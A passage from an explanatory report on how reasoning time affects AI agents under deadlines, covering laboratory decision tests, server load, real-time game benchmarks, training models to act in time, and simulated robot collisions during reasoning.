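A laboratory can also choose between models. Barazandeh and colleagues tested four Anthropic models on 480 decisions, split equally into easy, medium and hard. A decision was easy if two simple rules both gave the best answer, and hard if neither did. The table shows each model's average gain, out of a possible 0.476.

| Model and mode | By 2.1 seconds | By 4 seconds | By 10 seconds | All answers |
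|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, faster service | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

Opus gave some of the best answers but delivered the least by the 2.1-second deadline. With faster service, at twice the price per token, Opus was the best choice for deadlines of four seconds or longer. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet in fast mode did better than every model that reasoned before answering.

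The stronger models took longer on harder decisions. Opus chose the best action in 88% of hard decisions, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Haiku and Sonnet in fast mode stayed near one second but chose the best action in only 17% to 28% of hard decisions. Within 2.1 seconds, no model delivered more than 0.044 of a possible 0.422 in value per hard decision. However, hard decisions made up only 2.5% of the original pool, so these differences would be smaller in an ordinary workload.

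A biased estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the study, choosing a model from the separate averages rather than the paired records changed the net value in only four of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and each of those differences could have been due to chance. The separate averages are more misleading when a laboratory needs to know how much value a model will deliver, for example to decide whether to pay for it.

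A laboratory can request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. The software uses the thinking answer if it arrives in time, otherwise the fast answer, and rejects the sample only if both are late. This is close to the earlier idea of producing a quick answer and replacing it if a better one arrives. On Haiku's recorded answers, the rule earned an average of 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode at each deadline, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test with 600 decisions, the estimated gain was 0.0125, but the test was too small to rule out zero gain.

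### When many requests share a server

Extra requests also put more load on a server, which can make answers late even if the model reasons no longer than before. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this by running Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a laboratory to run itself, on a single graphics processor. They sent either 8 or 56 requests at once, with a 45-second deadline.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
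|---|---|---|
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of a thinking answer | 39.4 seconds | 87.4 seconds |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 35.8 tokens a second | 17.4 tokens a second |
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens a second | 438 tokens a second |
| Average arrival of a fast answer | 2.6 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

With 56 requests, only one of the 72 scored thinking answers arrived in time. Yet the server's total output had tripled, so an operator watching only that figure would have thought the system was working better.

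The heavier load added 48 seconds to a thinking answer, about 40 of them while the server was generating it. The server worked on many answers at once, so each one progressed at about half the speed. Queueing caused only a small part of the delay, unlike at Waymo, where requests for human confirmation were late because they waited in a queue. Fast answers were only seven tokens long, and all of them still arrived in time.

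If the first token appears after t₀ seconds and the server then writes r tokens a second, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds only if

n ≤ r·(s − t₀)

With 8 requests, this allows about 35.8 × (45 − 2.1) ≈ 1,540 tokens. With 56 requests, it allows about 17.4 × (45 − 10) ≈ 610 tokens. The median thinking answer with 56 requests was about 1,260 tokens, roughly twice what the deadline allowed.

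A laboratory could use this formula to decide when to switch to fast mode. To arrive in time, an answer of 1,260 tokens that starts after ten seconds needs a speed of 36 tokens a second, which is about the server's speed with 8 requests. The formula is only a rough guide, because speeds and starting times vary. It predicted that 11% of the actual answers at the heavier load would arrive in time, but only 1.4% did.

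On these decisions, thinking was worse than fast mode even at the lighter load. It delivered 0.194 per decision, compared with 0.281 for fast mode, because its answers were only slightly better and a fifth of them missed the deadline. At the heavier load, thinking delivered almost exactly what the fallback would have, while fast mode still delivered 0.281.

Laboratory requests would rarely all arrive at the same moment. In the researchers' simulations, up to 56 laboratories working at their normal pace in fast mode did not fully load the processor. The sharp fall in on-time answers therefore shows what can happen when many requests arrive at once, which a laboratory should not expect on an ordinary day. The result also comes from one model on one processor.

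### The effect of a cautious fallback

In these tests, rejecting was usually the right decision. In one set of 600 samples, accepting was best for only 170, so software that ignored the model and rejected everything would have been right 72% of the time. A fallback that is usually right limits the harm from late answers. Most of the value of answering on time therefore comes from the samples that should be accepted, and Haiku tended to reason longest about those.

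Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the software accepted a sample whenever the answer was late. Only a rejection could then add value, and Haiku's rejections usually arrived sooner than its acceptances. At four and six seconds, the separate averages now understated thinking's advantage instead of overstating it. At 2.1 seconds, the error went in opposite directions in the original test and the repeat.

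This riskier fallback also made lateness much more harmful. In the original test at 2.1 seconds, thinking delivered 0.222 less per decision than fast mode, compared with 0.025 less when late answers led to rejection. In the repeat, thinking's apparent lead of 0.025 turned into a deficit of 0.265. The researchers had not planned this check in advance, but the differences are large.

The simulation barely penalizes its cautious fallback, rejecting the sample, but throwing away a good sample in a real laboratory can waste materials and instrument time. Suppose each rejection lowered the score by an extra 0.3 because the laboratory had to make the sample again. Accepting would then be the better choice whenever the chance of a good sample was above 35%, instead of 50%. Late acceptances would lose more value, and automatic rejection would be the wrong choice more often.

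The simulation also ends after a single decision, so it does not measure how a late answer could affect later ones. In a longer experiment, a rejected sample could delay the next step or leave the model with less information for later choices.

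## Games that do not pause, and training a model to act in time

Language models usually learn to reason on tasks that do not change while they think, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. In the phone and laboratory tests, some of these models found the right answer but gave it too late. Simple video games are convenient for studying this problem because researchers can set the speed and losing harms no one. A model can also play thousands of times, so researchers can train it to answer in time as well as measure how late it is.

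### A clock that counts tokens

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games for language models. In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while, and the game ends if the snake hits an obstacle or its own body. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner.

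The games measure time in tokens instead of seconds, so a slow server doesn't change the result. Each game moves forward one step whenever the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, a fallback action runs. In Freeway and Snake, the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked, it stands still.

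Wen and colleagues could also make the games harder without making them faster, by lengthening the route across the road, adding obstacles for the snake or extending the kitchen counter. They converted all rewards to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged 32 runs of each game in every setting.

### A fast model that reads a slow model's unfinished reasoning

A *reactive agent* chooses an action at every step. The main reactive agent was DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. A *planning agent* reasons for as many steps as it needs, then outputs a series of moves. The planning agent was DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its plan is based on the state of the game when it started reasoning, which may be several steps out of date by the time it finishes.

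In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple, got trapped and crashed three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier while the fallback action kept the snake moving.

*AgileThinker*, the method Wen and colleagues propose, runs both models at the same time. The slow model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the fast model chooses a move using the latest game state and whatever the slow model has written so far, so the agent always has an action ready.

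Simply cutting off a slow model works much worse. When the researchers stopped R1 after 4,000 tokens and forced it to act, it averaged 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. Most interrupted attempts produced no useful move.

The fast model also needs enough time to use what it reads, and it did badly with only 500 tokens per step. AgileThinker did best when the fast model's allowance roughly matched the length of the longest answers it would write without a limit, about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

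### Scores under difficulty and time pressure

With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The slow model therefore improved scores substantially on hard games but not on easy ones.

The next table shows the effect of time pressure at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
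|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score fell by 0.15 when the time per step halved from 32,000 tokens to 16,000, and by another 0.66 when it halved again to 8,000. A developer who tested the agent only at the two slower speeds would have had little warning of the larger drop.

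Despite these averages, AgileThinker scored lower than the reactive agent in some settings. At 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.42 in Snake, compared with the reactive agent's 0.48. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games at the same speed, the reactive agent was slightly ahead in two of the three games. The slow model may have had too little time to write anything useful before the situation changed.

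AgileThinker also uses more computing power than a single model. To check whether this explained its success, Wen and colleagues made its two models take turns, so that together they generated tokens no faster than one model would. The average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work between them.

### From tokens to seconds

Wen and colleagues then tested whether token counts are a fair substitute for time. On DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, and the number of tokens explained more than 99% of the variation in running time. They repeated the games on a real clock, with one game step every six minutes, enough time for about 8,000 tokens.

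| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker still performed best in every game. But a game that moves once every six minutes is extremely slow, and even the highest time pressure in the token-based tests would allow about three minutes per step at this speed. The results show how thinking time and the pace of change interact, but they don't show that AgileThinker could control anything as fast as a car.

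Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used much faster games in *The World Won't Wait*. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Tetris and a version of Snake that can move every two-thirds of a second. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which chooses from a list of options in about half a second.

When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When they kept running, it scored 1.51 out of 100 on average, compared with 13.51 for Jev. Speed alone was not enough. One model answered in a quarter of a second but scored 7.42, while the best of the 13 models took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. Kang and colleagues had also found that the fastest model lost in *Street Fighter*.

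### Moving the slow thinking to before the game

A model that takes 19 seconds to respond can't help during a fast game, but it can help beforehand. In Pan and colleagues' method, GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher. It studies games that Jev lost, returns to saved positions and tries other moves while the game is paused. It then writes short instructions for Jev, such as "release the jump button before trying to jump again" in Mario. Jev tries out the draft in a running game, and the teacher revises it. The software adopts the new instructions only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

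After two rounds, Jev's average score on the test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Practice seems to have been essential. After one round, the score was 13.08 with instructions based only on studying lost games and 19.35 with instructions based on both kinds of practice. However, the amount of practice differed between versions of the method.

The same instructions raised the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05. About four-fifths of that gain came from a single game, so it is weak evidence that the instructions work well for other models in general.

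The instructions work like the stored rule in Horvitz's example of the patient whose blood pressure collapses. But the teacher needs an environment that it can save, pause and reset, which a team can provide with a copy of its software but not with a busy street.

### Learning how long to think

In AgileThinker, a developer decides how much of each step the fast model gets. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make a similar choice during play. Their agent plans by trying out possible future moves in an exact copy of the game, without a language model. The small network chooses whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames, and a fast policy supplies the moves while a longer plan is in progress.

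Compared with the best fixed planning time, this network raised the agent's score from 2,149 to 2,370 in Pac-Man, from 27.6 to 45.6 in Tetris and from 14.9 to 16.5 in Snake. Computation per frame was the same throughout, so the gain came from planning at better moments.

In Pac-Man, the network chose the shortest planning time when a ghost was close and the longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it mostly acted at once on a nearly empty board and planned for longer on a crowded one. In Snake, it planned for longer when few safe routes were left. Longer planning was therefore worthwhile when the main threat was a wrong move, but not when the threat was approaching.

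The network learned that distinction without anyone programming it in, because the ghosts kept moving during planning. The score therefore depended on both the quality of a plan and how long the planning took.

### Training a language model in a moving world

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, applied this idea to a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to play Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game similar to Freeway. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. The training had three parts.

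The first was practice in a game that keeps moving. If the model is still reasoning when the time for a step runs out, the game advances without an action. In Frogger, the frog then stays in its lane, where a car can hit it. The reward therefore depends on when the model answers as well as what it answers.

The second was to insert new observations during reasoning. Normally a model sees the new state of a game only after it has acted. Schneider and colleagues added each new state to the text the model was still writing. If a car appears in a lane that was clear when the model began reasoning, the model can change its plan before it moves, which reduces the risk of acting on a stale observation.

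The third was to increase the time pressure gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per game step, and the researchers shortened this every 40 training steps, each time by the same proportion. To get from 1,600 tokens to 50 over 640 training steps, they had to multiply the interval each time by

(50 / 1,600)^(40/640) ≈ 0.81

The interval therefore shrank from 1,600 tokens to about 1,290, then to about 1,040, and so on. The model could first learn to play well, then learn to do so with less and less reasoning.

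Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure the effect of each. The table shows the average reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum. The unseen task has a goal that was not used in training.

| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | Unseen task, 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
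| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| New observations added | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Rising time pressure added | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in a moving game helped most, adding an average of 48 percentage points. New observations helped mainly at the slowest of the three speeds, and raising the pressure gradually helped mainly at the faster ones. At the highest speed on the unseen task, the last two parts together added only 8 points. These figures come from adding the parts in only one order, and another order might give different contributions.

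### How the trained model compared with others

All the alternatives that Schneider and colleagues tested also started from Qwen3-4B. One model trained in games that paused until it acted. Another, called S1, trained with software that forced it to act before each game step ended. A third learned to act without reasoning. They also built a version of AgileThinker from the model trained in games that paused.

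The next table shows how much of its reward each method lost, averaged over both games, when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50.

| Method | Loss on practised tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in waiting games | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| S1, forced to act in time | 43% | 54% |
| Trained with all three parts | 18% | 31% |

The model without reasoning always answered almost at once, so it lost no reward to delay, but its rewards were low at every speed. On practised tasks, it earned an average of 33 percentage points less than the model trained with all three parts.

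The comparison with AgileThinker does not fairly test the original method. Wen and colleagues used two much larger DeepSeek models and gave them thousands of tokens per step, while the version in the comparison used a small model with at most 400. That model also had not been trained under time pressure.

The unseen tasks were to cross the road and return to the start in Frogger, and to eat numbered food in the right order in Snake. Averaged over all speeds, the model trained with all three parts earned 83% of the maximum reward on these tasks, compared with 61% for S1 and 18% each for AgileThinker and the model trained in waiting games. The model without reasoning earned about 28%. These tasks set new goals in familiar games, so the results don't show how the model would do in a new game or outside games.

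### Failing by acting and failing by waiting

Schneider and colleagues sorted the failures on the unseen Frogger task into two kinds. In a *logic error*, the model makes a wrong move, such as stepping in front of a visible car. In a *real-time error*, something happens to it before it acts, such as a car hitting it while it is reasoning.

| Method | Tokens per step | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Games won |
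|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in waiting games | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Trained in waiting games | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| S1, forced to act in time | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| S1, forced to act in time | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained with all three parts | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Trained with all three parts | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

At the highest speed, the model trained in games that pause while it thinks made no wrong moves but lost every game because it answered too late. In a paused game, it would have looked almost flawless to its developers. S1 always answered in time but often had too little time to reason. The model trained with all three parts made both late and wrong moves, but far fewer in total at high speed. At the lowest speed, S1 won slightly more often than this model, so the new training helped mainly when time was short.

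The evidence comes from one small model playing two simple games with a few possible moves. Schneider and colleagues measured time only in tokens, which leaves out delays from networks, cameras and motors. Their method also needs a world whose speed the trainer can control, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

The rewards also combine safety and success in a single score. In the main Snake task, a snake that eats four of the five apples and then crashes still earns 0.8, losing only the reward for the last apple. In Wen and colleagues' version, the penalty for dying is the same as for missing one apple. Pan and colleagues score an agent by its furthest progress in a game, so a later crash doesn't lower the score. An agent can therefore score well in any of these games despite a crash that would be unacceptable in a real vehicle or robot.

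### What training in a waiting world fails to teach

None of the game studies was designed to train a cautious agent, so their relevance to safety training is an inference. Suppose a developer wants an agent to check its work before risky actions, and trains it in a simulator that pauses while it thinks. In the worked example near the start of the report, the expected loss combined the risk of error with the loss from waiting. In this simulator, the loss from waiting is always zero. The agent can learn when checking prevents mistakes, but it gets no signal about when pausing is dangerous.

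A robot might stop for ten seconds to check its grip on a cup, or stop for ten seconds in the path of a forklift to work out which way to turn. If both pauses prevent the same number of mistakes, a simulator that freezes while the robot thinks rewards them equally, even though in the real world the forklift could crush the robot during the second pause.

Developers sometimes subtract a small amount of reward for every token to discourage needlessly long reasoning. The penalty for delay is the same whether the agent is beside the cup or in front of the forklift, so the agent learns to be brief in general and may hurry when a pause would be harmless.

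A language model has already learned from its training text that standing in front of a forklift is dangerous, and a developer can also warn it that the world keeps moving. Tests with a simulated robot suggest that the model may still not act on this information.

### Collisions while the agent thinks

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models as controllers of a robot moving through simulated city streets. The robot had to follow pavements and crossings to a destination without hitting anything, slipping on a hazard or breaking a traffic rule. The simulation paused while the model reasoned in one version and kept running in the other. The table shows average results on the most crowded streets.

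| Measure | Street freezes | Street keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that did so without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Decisions per run | 46 | 60 |
| Response time per decision | 17.3 seconds | 18.9 seconds |

About 84% of the collisions on the moving street happened while the model was reasoning. In many of them, pedestrians bumped into a robot that was standing still. Real people would probably walk around it, so the count may exaggerate the danger, but the comparison shows how much a paused test can miss. The ranking also changed, with Grok going from the third-fewest collisions on the frozen street to the most on the moving one.

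The instructions said whether the street would keep moving and encouraged shorter moves in busy scenes. The models did take shorter steps, and the share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%. Shorter moves let the robot look again sooner, but they also required more decisions, each of which added about 19 seconds among moving people. The models took no less time per decision than on the frozen street. These instructions did not teach the models when to think less, though better ones might have helped.

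More reasoning made the robot less safe overall. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort above each provider's default, collisions during movement fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per run because the models chose slightly safer moves. But collisions during reasoning rose from 34.3 to 56.1 because the robot spent much longer standing in the way.

### Training with a penalty for harm during delay

Xu and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-4B, in this simulator. This training comes close to teaching caution and time pressure together. The model earned 1 point per metre of progress and 100 points for reaching the destination. It lost 10 points for a collision while moving, 5 for a collision during the decision delay, 10 for breaking a traffic rule and 0.1 for every second. It learned first from recorded runs of an expert program that had access to pedestrians' speeds, and later from its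 own recorded runs as well.

| Method | Runs that reached the destination | Collisions per 100 metres | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with instructions only | 25% | 17.8 | 0.6 metres |
| Trained to copy the expert | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.1 metres |
| Trained with rewards, expert runs only | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.3 metres |
| Trained with rewards, expert runs and its own | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.9 metres |

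Training with rewards reduced collisions both during movement and during the delay. But every decision in training and testing took exactly three seconds, so the model could learn which moves were safe with that delay, but could not learn how long to think before each move.

Copying a careful expert also had an unexpected effect at crossings with signals, where the copied policy gave waiting only slightly more weight than moving. When the robot always took the action with the highest weight, it sometimes waited forever, and only 34.4% of runs reached the destination. The figures in the table come from a version that instead picked its actions at random according to these weights.

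The evidence is limited, because each method had only 32 test runs, all on the least crowded streets. The best model still averaged 1.6 collisions per run. In the reward, five metres of movement also offsets one collision during the delay. To prevent that, a developer could set a separate limit on collisions instead of adding everything into one score.

A training world that teaches how long to pause would have to let the model choose its own thinking time and make the consequences depend on the situation. Developers could adapt many existing simulators for this. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, point out that freezing a simulator while a model reasons can make slow planners look better than they are. They measure how long the model took and then advance the simulator by

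F = ⌈t × FPS⌉

where t is the thinking time in seconds, FPS is the number of simulated frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a model thinks for 2.5 seconds in a simulator with 30 frames a second, the world moves on by 75 frames before the model acts. If the training included both situations where a pause is harmless and situations where it is dangerous, the model would have a reason to learn the difference.
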